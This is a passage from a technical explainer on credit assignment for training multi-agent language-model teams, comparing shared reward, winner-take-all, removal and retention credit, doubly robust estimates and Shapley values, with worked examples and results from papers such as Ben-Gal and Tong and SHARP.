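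Both experiments measure how fast a team improves on its training tasks, and neither tests the team on new ones. They show that sorting messages into a few rough bins can provide enough information to train on when the outputs are letters or short functions. For a long report or a session of tool use, a few bins would have to capture whatever made a message good, and Deshmukh and colleagues have not tried COSAC on outputs that long.

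## Teams in which a router chooses one agent's answer

In the teams described so far, any agent's message could affect the final answer. In a routed team, several agents answer the same question independently, and a program called a router picks one answer to send to the user. Only that answer gets a score. If the score comes from the user, nobody learns how good the other answers were, although the agents that wrote them need training too.

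*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) compares three training signals for such teams. Shared reward gives every agent the score of the deployed answer. Winner-take-all gives that score to the agent that wrote the answer and zero to the others. Removal credit gives each agent that score minus what the team would have earned if the router had chosen only among the other agents' answers.

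### Two agents and a router

Suppose a team has two agents and a router that reads both answers. If exactly one answer is right, the router chooses it with probability 0.8. If both are right or both are wrong, it chooses each with probability 0.5. The table gives agent 1's signal in each case, averaged over the router's choice.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal credit |
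|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| wrong | right | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| right | wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the second row, agent 2 alone would have earned a reward of 1. Agent 1 gets a credit of −0.2 because its answer is wrong and the router might choose it.

Agent 1's training depends on how much more it gets for a right answer than for a wrong one. When agent 2 is wrong, this difference is 0.8 under all three signals. When agent 2 is right, the difference is 0.2 under shared reward and removal credit, which is what the team gains, and 0.5 under winner-take-all. The extra 0.3 comes from agent 2, whose expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when agent 1 is also right.

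### What winner-take-all trains an agent to do

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this holds in general. Let $U_i$ be the expected reward that agent $i$ collects under winner-take-all. The router deploys exactly one answer, so the team's expected reward is the sum $J=\sum_j U_j$. Winner-take-all follows the gradient of $U_i$ instead of $J$, and the difference is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}U_i-\nabla_{\theta_i}J=-\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{j\neq i}U_j.$$

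The bias therefore equals the reward that the other agents lose as the agent changes. It is zero if the agent's answer does not affect the other agents' reward on average. A router that picks without reading the answers meets this condition. If it always chose agent 1 with probability 0.8, a correct answer from agent 1 would add 0.8 to both signals, whatever agent 2 wrote. The bias is also zero if the other agents never earn any reward, because they then have none to lose.

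If the router favours better answers and rewards are never negative, the bias typically exaggerates the value of an improvement without reversing its sign. This can still misdirect training when an agent can't improve at everything. Suppose agent 1 could improve by 20 points on problems that agent 2 always solves, or by 10 points on problems that agent 2 never solves. The first change is worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the team, and the second is worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Winner-take-all credit for the two changes is 0.10 and 0.08, so it favours the first change, on problems the team can already solve.

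Winner-take-all rewards can also favor risky answers. In one of Ben-Gal and Tong's examples, an agent can write an answer that always earns 0.5, or one that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble earns the agent more on average because the router is more likely to pick its answer when it is good. With Ben-Gal and Tong's router and a competitor that always earns 0.5, the gamble raises the agent's expected reward from 0.25 to 0.31. It also raises the team's from 0.50 to 0.56, so the example doesn't show that the agent's interest conflicts with the team's. The team gains because variety in the answers is useful when the router can tell good ones from bad ones.

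The bias reduced the team's final reward in eight small artificial systems, where a computer could calculate every expected reward. After 4,000 training steps, teams with shared reward achieved on average 98.9% of the possible improvement, compared with 84.8% for teams with winner-take-all, which did worse in all eight systems.

### Why one number per agent isn't enough

Let $v(S)$ be the team's reward when only the agents in $S$ take part, with $v(\varnothing)=0$. If the agents interact, a developer can't give each agent a single number such that every group's value is the sum of its members' numbers. The group containing only agent $i$ fixes that agent's number at $v(\{i\})$, so every larger group would have to be worth exactly the sum of what its members earn alone.

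In a routed team, the value of a group of agents often differs from the sum of what its members are worth alone. If two agents both answer correctly, each is worth 1 alone, but together they are still worth only 1. Ben-Gal and Tong give the opposite case, in which two agents each earn 0 alone but 1 together. The Shapley value gives each of these agents 0.5, which adds up to the pair's value but is more than either earns alone.

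An agent's contribution therefore has to depend on which other agents are present:

$$\Delta_{i\mid S}=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

In the second case, an agent contributes 0 if it joins an empty team and 1 if the other agent is already there. When agents join one at a time, their contributions add up to the group's value regardless of the order, and Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no other definition of contribution has this property. A team of nine has 9 × 2⁸ = 2,304 such contributions, but training only requires comparing each agent with the other eight.

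### Deleting an agent or averaging over its answers

The two ways to define the team's value without an agent are removal and retention. Removal deletes the agent's answer and lets the router choose among the rest. Retention keeps the agent in the team and averages the team's value over the answers that agent might have written, with the other agents' answers fixed. The credit that results from retention is the aristocrat utility with a router added.

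Suppose each agent in the example is right half the time. When agent 2 is right, the team earns 1 if agent 1 is also right and 0.8 if agent 1 is wrong. The average is 0.9, so agent 1's retention credits are +0.1 and −0.1. When agent 2 is wrong, they are +0.4 and −0.4. As with the planner and solver, the two credits in each pair differ by as much as the corresponding removal credits but average zero. Agent 1's removal credits average +0.15, because the team succeeds 65% of the time and agent 2 alone succeeds 50% of the time.

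Both credits are gradient-correct if the agents answer independently, because what they subtract then depends only on the other agents' answers. For smaller groups, retention still uses the full team's score, so its credits stay gradient-correct even if they average over more agents' answers, and a Shapley average of them would be gradient-correct too. Removal uses the score of the smaller team instead. For example, agent 1's removal credit relative to an empty team is its own score, which rises by 1 when its answer changes from wrong to right, even though the full team gains only 0.2 when agent 2 is right too. A Shapley average of removal credits includes such terms, so in general it is not gradient-correct.

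A critic can learn the retention averages from ordinary training runs if it is given a random subset of the answers and trained to predict the reward. Its best prediction is the average reward given those answers, as long as the choice of subset doesn't depend on what the answers contain or how they scored. Even a bad critic can't bias the update if its input excludes the agent's answer and it wasn't trained on the current run. But its errors still make the credit wrong, which matters if a developer wants to use the credit as an explanation.

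### Three sources of noise

The choice among gradient-correct signals again comes down to noise, which Ben-Gal and Tong split into three parts. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of agent $i$'s answer. Let $\bar R$ be the expected reward once all the answers are known, before the router chooses. A signal $X_i$ can then be written as $\bar R-\beta+\zeta$, where $\beta$ is a baseline computed from the other agents' answers and $\zeta$ is random error that averages zero for any given set of answers. The total variance of the update is

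$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[g_i(\bar R-b^\star)\big]}_{\text{floor}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_i\rVert^2(b^\star-\beta)^2\big]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g_i\rVert^2\zeta^2\big]}_{\text{estimation noise}}.$$

Here $b^\star$ is the least noisy baseline possible given the other agents' answers. The floor remains even with a perfect baseline and no estimation error. The mismatch measures how far the actual baseline is from the best one. The last part includes randomness in the router's choice and any error in filling in missing scores.

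In the two-agent example, $b^\star$ is the retention average, which is 0.9 when agent 2 is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. If we set $\lVert g_i\rVert^2$ to 1 for both possible answers, agent 1's noise is as follows.

| Signal | Floor | Baseline mismatch | Estimation noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.0225 | 0.4850 | 0.0800 | 0.5875 |
| Shared reward minus its average | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.0800 | 0.1650 |
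| Observed reward minus agent 2's solo reward | 0.0225 | 0.0850 | 0.0800 | 0.1875 |
| Exact removal credit | 0.0225 | 0.0850 | 0 | 0.1075 |
| Exact retention credit | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |

Subtracting the team's plain average reward, 0.65, removes most of the noise. Subtracting agent 2's solo reward instead works slightly less well. Exact removal credit does better than both only because it averages over the router's choices, which requires scoring both answers.

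### Estimating scores that nobody recorded

If the team only has the score of the deployed answer, it has to estimate the others. It can do so from the router's probabilities, which statisticians call propensities, and a model that predicts how well each answer would score. Let $I$ be the agent whose answer the router picked, $R$ its reward, $p_j$ the probability of picking agent $j$'s answer and $\hat\mu_j$ the predicted score of that answer. The estimated score is

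$$\hat r_j=\hat\mu_j+\frac{\mathbf{1}\{I=j\}}{p_j}\,(R-\hat\mu_j).$$

For answers the router didn't pick, this is just the prediction. For the one it picked, the formula adds the prediction's error, scaled up to make up for all the times the router would have picked something else. Removal credit then compares the router's average over all the answers with its average after removing agent $i$, where $p_j^{-i}$ are the new probabilities:

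$$\hat\Delta_i=\sum_j p_j\hat r_j-\sum_{j\neq i}p_j^{-i}\hat r_j.$$

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proposed this kind of estimate for learning from logged choices. The estimate is doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are accurate. A team that runs its own router knows the propensities exactly, so poor predictions add noise but no bias.

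However, the estimate can be very noisy. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) explains that the variance depends largely on how closely the probabilities being evaluated match those that produced the data. Suppose a router picks agent 1 in 99% of runs and agent 2 in the rest. Without agent 1, it would pick agent 2 every time, so agent 2's probability would rise from 0.01 to 1. The estimate for that case would rely on about 1% of the runs, each weighted by 100.

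Routers often become very confident in their choice of agent. *RouterWorld* (2026) found that several routers that received only the chosen model's result ended up always picking the same model. In *CERA-MoA* (2026), an agent that solves a query becomes more likely to receive similar queries. This is meant to produce specialists, but it also makes the other agents less likely to be chosen for those queries.

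Setting a minimum value for the denominator would limit the extreme credits, but Ben-Gal and Tong show that the update might then no longer be gradient-correct. Having the router explore is safer because it gives every answer an actual minimum chance of deployment.

### A signal without the division

Ben-Gal and Tong's hybrid signal uses the same predictions but never divides by a propensity:

$$X_i=R-\hat\mu_I+\sum_jp_j\hat\mu_j-\sum_{j\neq i}p_j^{-i}\hat\mu_j^{-i}.$$

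The first three terms replace part of the randomness in the router's choice with an average. If the router happened to pick an answer with a low predicted score, the signal subtracts that prediction and adds the average prediction. The last sum is the baseline, whose predictions, $\hat\mu_j^{-i}$, do not depend on anything agent $i$ wrote.

Suppose agent 1's answer is right and agent 2's is wrong, and the predictor estimates their scores at 0.9 and 0.2. The table gives agent 1's credit for each choice the router might make.

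| Router's probabilities | Answer picked | Doubly robust credit | Hybrid signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | agent 1's | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| | agent 2's | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | agent 1's | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| | agent 2's | 20.49 | 0.49 |

The doubly robust credits average 0.80 and 0.99, the true removal credits, but the average with the confident router depends on a credit of 20.49 in one run out of a hundred. The hybrid credits average 0.60 and 0.79, both 0.2 too low because the predictor's estimate for agent 2's answer is 0.2 too high. That error doesn't depend on what agent 1 wrote, so it leaves the expected update unchanged. The hybrid is therefore suitable for training but doesn't reliably measure an agent's removal credit.

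The hybrid also needs good predictions. Ben-Gal and Tong tried a small network trained on the deployed answers and a simpler rule that predicts an answer's score from the share of the other sampled answers with the same final number. This rule needs no scores. It suits arithmetic, where correct answers match and mistakes tend to differ. It would work less well for essays, or for questions on which the agents share a misconception.

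The baseline has to leave out all of the agent's answers to the question, including those from other samples, because the update compares samples with each other. In 40 small systems, leaving out only the current answer caused a median bias of 17% of the gradient's size.

### When scoring the other answers is possible

All these estimates are unnecessary if a program can score every answer with little computation, as it can on school mathematics. *MoRSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a router that chooses which adapters a model uses for each part of a programming task. It samples several routes, generates several outputs on each and scores them all. The adapters learn from comparisons between outputs on the same route, and the router learns from comparisons between the routes' average scores, so an adapter's credit doesn't depend on whether the router happened to pick a good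 route. *Shared Prefixes, Better Credit* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a router by trying its different options from the same point in a discussion.

Another option is to score the unselected answers in only some runs. Ben-Gal and Tong derive a rule that favours runs where the estimate is likely to be far off, the error would have a large effect on the update, and scoring takes few resources. They tested it on recorded answers with a budget for scoring a quarter of the runs. For doubly robust credit, a practical version of the rule left 24% as much error as choosing runs at random. Most of that advantage came from picking runs with a large propensity correction, which one can see before scoring anything.

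### Noise in a team of three

Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise on GSM8K with three agents running on Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model. Each agent had its own adapter and a different instruction about how to lay out its work. For every problem, each agent wrote four answers, and a learned router picked one answer from each set of three. The measurements used newly trained teams and problems not used to design the hybrid. The table gives the variance of the updates relative to shared reward.

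| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Doubly robust, learned predictions | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Doubly robust, agreement | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Hybrid, learned predictions | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Exact removal credit | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Doubly robust credit became much noisier as the router grew more confident. After 150 updates with learned predictions, its ratio was 38.8 for the agent that received most of the traffic, and 4.05 and 2.43 for the other two. The hybrid avoided this problem, but it beat shared reward only when it used agreement.

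Exact removal credit requires a score for every answer, so it shows how much noise a better estimate could still remove. Averaged over both stages of training, its ratio was 0.37. Replacing only the observed reward with its average over the router's choices lowered the ratio to 0.58, while using only the exact removal baseline lowered it to 0.79. As in the worked example, randomness in the router's choices mattered more than the choice of baseline.

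### Lower noise without better training

Less noise did not measurably improve the teams. Ben-Gal and Tong trained three-agent teams for 500 updates with seven random seeds per signal, and tested each agent on 1,319 problems. The agents gained an average of 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.4 with doubly robust credit and 3.3 with the hybrid. The difference between the hybrid and shared reward was −1.3 points, with a 95% interval of −6.2 to +3.5.

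They had recorded four predictions about these runs in advance, and all four were wrong. The most important prediction was that the hybrid would beat doubly robust credit. It led by 2.9 points after the first five seeds ($p=0.007$), but the lead disappeared when they added the two further seeds they had planned. In one of those two, an agent trained on the hybrid increasingly left out the line with its final answer, and its accuracy fell from 54.1% to 22.2% in the second half of training. If that agent had stayed at its starting accuracy, the hybrid's average gain would have been about 4.7 points, level with shared reward. The same agent also collapsed with shared reward in a trial at five times the learning rate, so the hybrid is not the only signal that can cause this.

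The bias of winner-take-all was also hard to detect in practice. Ben-Gal and Tong predicted that after 150 updates, the average winner-take-all update would differ measurably from the average shared-reward update, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In earlier training runs, teams answered 60.6% of the problems correctly with winner-take-all, 60.1% with shared reward and 59.9% with doubly robust credit. This is weak evidence that the bias is harmless, because there were only two winner-take-all runs and a precision problem in the software left many weights unchanged in two agents.

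The first version of the paper reported the opposite, with 41% for doubly robust credit and 37% for winner-take-all. That result came from one run of each method on 128 test problems, so the difference was about five problems.

### How GRPO reverses the ranking

The 500-update runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it made the hybrid's updates 1.92 times as noisy as those of shared reward. Without the division, the hybrid's updates were less noisy than those of shared reward. Limiting the size of each update also made the hybrid noisier, with a ratio of 1.61. Ben-Gal and Tong had predicted both reversals. Both operations fix the scale of an update, so they scale a signal whose values are usually small back up. This problem also affects other credit methods.

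If four answers all lead to a reward of 1, shared reward gives no update. The hybrid might give them credits of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of about +1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2. The model then learns from small prediction errors as if they were large differences in quality. CCPO also standardizes its credits, so a less noisy estimate wouldn't necessarily give it less noisy updates.

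### Nine agents and a random router

In a larger team, most of the shared reward is unrelated to any particular agent. Ben-Gal and Tong tested this with nine agents and a router that picked one answer at random. Three seats held answers from an untrained agent, and the other six held three copies each of two agents. One copy of each agent learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all, and one from doubly robust removal credit with agreement predictions. All three signals have the same expected update here, because a random router removes the bias of winner-take-all, so the test isolates the effect of noise.

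The variance of removal credit was 8 to 9% of that of shared reward, and the variance of winner-take-all credit was about 30%. When the router chooses another agent's answer, shared reward gives an agent that answer's full score. Removal credit gives it only one eighth of the difference between that score and the predicted score, with the sign reversed. Every propensity is at least one ninth, so the extreme credits never occur.

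The test, fixed in advance, covered 15 teams and three learning rates, giving 30 comparisons. Copies trained on removal credit beat those trained on shared reward in 24 comparisons, by an average of 8.8 points ($p=7.5\times10^{-5}$). They beat the winner-take-all copies in 21, by an average of 2.3 points, but this was not statistically significant ($p=0.071$). The table gives the average lead of removal credit in percentage points, with 95% intervals. It also includes six teams at higher learning rates, which were not part of the test.

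| Learning rate | Teams | Over shared reward | Over winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 5 | +4.3 (2.4 to 6.2) | +2.5 (0.7 to 4.4) |
| 0.00001 | 5 | +2.0 (−5.4 to 9.5) | −1.6 (−6.8 to 3.6) |
| 0.00002 | 5 | +20.0 (−2.9 to 43.0) | +5.9 (0.5 to 11.3) |
| 0.00004 | 3 | +37.7 (12.1 to 63.4) | +3.4 (−17.0 to 23.8) |
| 0.00008 | 3 | +8.7 (−28.6 to 46.0) | +6.3 (−22.8 to 35.3) |

Much of removal credit's average lead over shared reward comes from the highest rate tested. It is fairer to compare the signals at their own best rates. At those rates, the gains over the untrained agents were 8.3 points for removal credit, 6.5 for winner-take-all and 2.8 for shared reward. Removal credit did best at 0.00002, twice the best rate for the other two. Its lead over shared reward was 5.5 points, but the interval runs from 0.1 to 20.0, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

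Winner-take-all is far simpler than removal credit, requires no predictions, and here achieved most of the same gain. But a developer would rarely want a random router. If the router reads the answers, winner-take-all becomes biased again, and removal credit may have to divide by small propensities.

Ben-Gal and Tong measured the noise, but not the training gains, with two such routers. The first, in the team of nine, favoured answers that agreed with others but picked at random a fifth of the time. It chose a correct answer 75% of the time, compared with 63% for the random router, and removal credit still had only 16 to 20% of the variance of shared reward. The second was the confident router from the three-agent experiment, now choosing among six agents. After 150 updates, the ratio was 0.93 for doubly robust credit with agreement and 0.60 for the hybrid.

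## Planner-and-worker teams with tools, and the Shapley value

The agents in a routed team all answer the same question. In a planner-and-worker team, one agent, the planner, splits the question into subtasks and sends each to a worker, which uses tools such as web search and reports back. The planner then writes the answer. A worker might find the one fact the answer depends on, repeat information the planner already had, or mislead the planner.

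*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy), a method for training such teams. A single model plays every role, with a different prompt for each.

### Three rewards for each agent

Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the final answer in run $\tau$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tau^{\setminus m}$ be the same run with worker $m$ removed. SHARP gives each agent the reward

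$$\bar R_m=\alpha R(\tau)+\beta C_m+\gamma T_m,\qquad \alpha=\beta=0.9,\quad \gamma=0.1.$$

The term $R(\tau)$ is the shared reward. $T_m$ is the average validity score of the agent's tool calls, or zero if it made none. (SHARP's printed algorithm adds these scores up instead of averaging them, which would pay an agent for making more calls.) $C_m$ is the agent's own credit. For a worker and for the planner, which has the index 0, it is

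$$C_m=R(\tau)-R(\tau^{\setminus m}),\qquad C_0=\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\max(C_m,0),$$

where $K$ is the number of workers in the run and $\lambda$ is a scale factor. SHARP samples eight runs per question and standardizes each agent's reward over the group, as GRPO does.

Leaving tool calls aside, a worker receives 1.8 if its report turned a wrong answer into a right one, and −0.9 if it did the opposite. If the report made no difference, the worker receives 0.9 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. All four cases follow from

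$$\alpha R(\tau)+\beta C_m=1.8\,R(\tau)-0.9\,R(\tau^{\setminus m}).$$

As with CCPO, the last term is a baseline if the run without the worker doesn't depend on what the worker wrote. In that case, the worker's expected update before standardization is 1.8 times the update from shared reward, so it has the same direction, but this isn't guaranteed for the planner's credit.

### Removing a worker from a finished run

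SHARP defines $\tau^{\setminus m}$ by masking the worker and preserving "the environment, other agents and their interactions". Taken literally, this would also preserve the final answer, so every credit would be zero. Two example runs in the appendix clarify the procedure.

In one example, the planner was asked what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. At the planner's request, a worker searched the web and reported 92%. The planner gave that answer, which was correct. When SHARP hid the worker's report, the planner reasoned again and answered 85%, so the worker's credit was +1. This suggests that SHARP keeps the question and the planner's request fixed, hides the worker's report, and has the planner write a new final answer. The training times fit this reading, because computing credit for every worker raised the time per batch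 from 684 to 1,345 seconds, far more than it would take to hide some text and check the same answer again.

The planner's new reasoning mentioned that the tool's response "was masked", so its input was unusual in the way that Chen and colleagues object to in deletion.

Each example has only one worker, so neither shows what happens to later workers. Suppose the question is when the founder of a company was born. One worker finds the founder's name, and the planner then asks another worker for that person's date of birth. If SHARP hides the first report but preserves the later exchange, the name still appears in the planner's second request. The planner can still answer correctly, so the worker that found the name gets no credit. The comparison run would also depend on the hidden report, so it would no longer be a safe baseline. Regenerating everything after the hidden report would avoid both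 problems, but the later workers would have to search again.

In the other example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner answered accordingly. The answer key had "Democratic-Republican", which the planner gave when the report was hidden. The worker therefore received −1 for a historically correct report, because credit measures the worker's effect on the score, even when the answer key is wrong.

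### Either worker, or both

SHARP calculates a worker's credit by comparing the full team only with the team minus that worker. This is removal credit, not a Shapley value, despite SHARP's name. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives the Shapley formula and describes SHARP's credit as an approximation to it. Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes SHARP as using "sampled coalition-based attribution", but SHARP's formula involves no sampling of smaller teams.

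The difference matters when workers overlap or depend on each other. Suppose a team has two workers, A and B, and a planner that always takes part but cannot answer alone. The table gives the team's reward for each combination of workers and the credit each worker receives.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Removal credit, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either worker suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
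| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

If either worker is enough on its own, the first to join adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages ½. If both are needed, the last to join adds 1, and each again averages ½.

A developer who dropped every worker with zero removal credit would lose both workers in the first team and then have no answer. But the Shapley value averages over the dependence on teammates that Ben-Gal and Tong emphasize, so it gives ½ in both cases and can't distinguish a team with a spare worker from one without. For training, zero is the right credit for a redundant worker, since a better report from it could not have improved this result.

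SHARP could compute the true Shapley values for two workers with one more run, in which it hides both reports.

Overlap seems to be common. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) covers six pairings of different language models on 32 tasks. In every pairing, the joint result on most tasks was lower than the sum of the two solo results. In one pairing, GPT-5 scored 0.932 alone but had a Shapley value of 0.668.

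### A planner that never gets negative credit

SHARP gives the planner the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero. If the planner requests a search that ruins an answer it would otherwise have got right, it receives the same credit as if the answer would have been wrong whether or not it requested the search. The planner still loses the shared reward, but its own credit does not discourage such requests.

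Ignoring negative credits also lets the planner earn a bonus by calling a useless worker on questions it is unsure about. Suppose the planner answers correctly half the time, with or without the worker's report. The two answers are separate draws, so the worker gets +1 in a quarter of runs and −1 in another quarter, which average to zero. The planner's credit still averages $\lambda/4$, because the −1s are ignored.

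Averaging over workers can also discourage useful backup. Suppose a worker finds a necessary fact 80% of the time, and the planner fails without it. One worker gives a success rate of 80%, and two working independently give 96%. With one worker, the planner's expected reward is

$$0.9\times0.8+0.9\lambda\times0.8=0.72+0.72\lambda.$$

With two, a worker gets credit only when the other fails. This happens in 32% of runs, and the planner then gets half of $\lambda$ because it averages over both workers. Its expected reward is

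$$0.9\times0.96+0.9\lambda\times0.16=0.864+0.144\lambda.$$

For any $\lambda$ above 0.25, the planner earns more with one worker, although the team fails five times as often.

### How much SHARP improved

SHARP's developers trained the team on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. They tested it on 200 other MuSiQue questions and on three other datasets, none of which were used in training. GAIA-text and FRAMES require research and reasoning, and WebWalkerQA requires following links through websites. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the methods that used the same model, Qwen3-8B.

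| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained (Plan-Search) | 36.35 | 27.48 | 6.77 | 28.48 | 24.77 |
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| CARD | 45.00 | 32.89 | 7.38 | 27.31 | 28.15 |
| COA | 44.28 | 32.00 | 7.22 | 32.10 | 28.90 |
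| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The headline claims are gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other teams. These are relative gains over the average of each group of baselines, untrained ones included:

$$\frac{32.56}{(24.77+27.89)/2}=1.2366,\qquad \frac{32.56}{(26.34+28.15+28.90+30.81)/4}=1.1405.$$

SHARP beats the best method in each group by 4.67 and 1.75 percentage points. Its lead over MATPO is the most informative because MATPO also trains a planner and workers, but with shared reward only. That lead is 3.76 points on MuSiQue (seven to eight questions), 2.05 on GAIA-text, 1.03 on WebWalkerQA and 0.19 on FRAMES. A fairer comparison would give MATPO twice the training time, since SHARP took about twice as long per batch with credit as without it.

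SHARP also tests each kind of credit separately on MuSiQue. Accuracy rose from 47.00% to 47.60% with credit for the planner alone, to 48.00% with credit for the workers alone, and to 50.76% with both. SHARP concludes that the two kinds reinforce each other. That may be true, but the separate gains amount to about one and two questions out of 200. The 47.00% baseline is also identical to MATPO's score. If the baseline is MATPO, the full gain includes the effect of rewarding valid tool calls.

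Training also raised the share of worker calls with positive credit from 11.03% to 12.96% and lowered the share with negative credit, which the paper calls harmful, from 5.48% to 4.40%. The average credit per call therefore rose from about 0.056 to 0.086. Even after training, hiding the worker's report did not change the score in about 83% of calls. Some of those workers were useless, but others may have found a fact that another worker also found. Some calls may also have been counted as harmful by chance, because the credit depends on a single new draw of the planner's answer.

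### Splitting a shared finding

True Shapley values are easy to compute when a team's product is a list of separate findings. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, trained teams of four agents to find contradictions planted in software documentation. Each agent submits its claims, and the team's result is the combined list without duplicates. To find what a smaller team would have earned, one can combine its members' claims and score that list without running any model again.

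One of their examples has three agents and four contradictions to find. A correct claim is worth 0.25 and a wrong one subtracts 0.0625. The table adds removal credit, calculated from the same scores.

| Agent's claims | Shared reward | Own score | Removal credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Contradiction 1 and one wrong claim | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
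| Three wrong claims | 0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Two agents found contradiction 1. Each agent's own score includes the contradiction's full value, neither gets removal credit for it, and the Shapley value splits it between them. Only the Shapley values add up to the team's score of 0.25.

In training, He and colleagues scored teams by F1, which combines precision (the share of claims that are right) with recall (the share of contradictions found). Precision was 33.3% before training, 15.3% with shared reward and 58.4% with Shapley credit. F1 was 10.5% before training, 10.9% with shared reward and 15.9% with Shapley credit. Shapley credit made the teams much more accurate in their claims, but recall was still only 9.2%, so they missed most of the contradictions. When they tested the same agents in teams of eight, Shapley credit raised F1 only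 from 19.5% to 20.1%.

Their training signal also includes some shared reward and passes half of an agent's positive credit to the agents whose messages that agent cites. They didn't train a team on removal credit, so the experiment doesn't show how much the averaging over smaller teams contributes. Because the agents read each other's messages while they work, taking an agent's claims off the list doesn't undo its influence on the others, and the citation rule can only partly make up for this.

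### Who gets the reward, and who gets the blame

When an agent's work changes what the others do, the smaller teams have to be run again. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying the recorded run up to the missing agent's first turn. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages, and a fixed substitute, such as a blank message or a reference model's output, replaces each of the missing agent's messages. This lets every later agent react to the absence, which they couldn't do if the recorded later exchanges were kept.

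If the team succeeds, each agent receives its Shapley value $\phi_i$, which their method then divides among the agent's $k$ messages. A judge, such as another language model, labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it furthers the agent's overall contribution, has no effect on it or works against it. With label $s_t$ and average label $\bar s$, message $t$ receives

$$r_t=\phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k}+c\,(s_t-\bar s)\right),\qquad 0<c\le\tfrac12.$$

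Suppose an agent with a Shapley value of 0.4 writes one message labelled +1 and another labelled 0. With $c=0.5$, the messages receive credits of 0.3 and 0.1. The credits always add up to the agent's Shapley value $\phi_i$, so an agent can't increase its total by writing more messages. But an irrelevant message can still receive some credit, and if all the labels are the same, every message gets an equal share.

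When the team fails, Yang and colleagues look for the first message that put the run off course and train the agent to prefer a better alternative, instead of using Shapley values. They argue that Shapley credits for a failure offer little guidance because they must add up to zero. However, the individual credits need not be zero. In the Virginia example, the planner alone scores 1, the worker alone scores 0 and the two together score 0. The planner's Shapley value is therefore +½ and the worker's is −½, which shows that the worker lowered the score.

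Yang and colleagues present the framework as theory and leave testing it for later work. Experiments would need to settle what should substitute for an absent agent. Yang and colleagues note that a very weak substitute makes a specialist look too valuable, while a strong one can hide a real contribution.

### The cost of Shapley values

If an empty team earns zero, computing exact Shapley values for $n$ agents requires scoring $2^n-1$ teams, while removal credit requires scoring $n+1$. The usual alternative is to sample random orders in which the agents could join and average what each agent adds when it joins. Each order takes up to $n$ runs, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a few hundred orders are enough to rank agents reliably. The last column assumes 200 orders and does not reuse scores when the same team comes up twice.

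| Agents | Removal credit | Exact Shapley value | 200 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 400 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 600 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 8 | 127 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 | 2,000 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,095 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,575 | 4,000 |

These figures assume that each team is scored once. A noisy reward would require several runs of each. The exact calculation is feasible for a small team. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) uses it for three agents, with seven evaluations per period. Sampling 200 orders takes fewer runs than the exact calculation only when there are about twelve or more agents.

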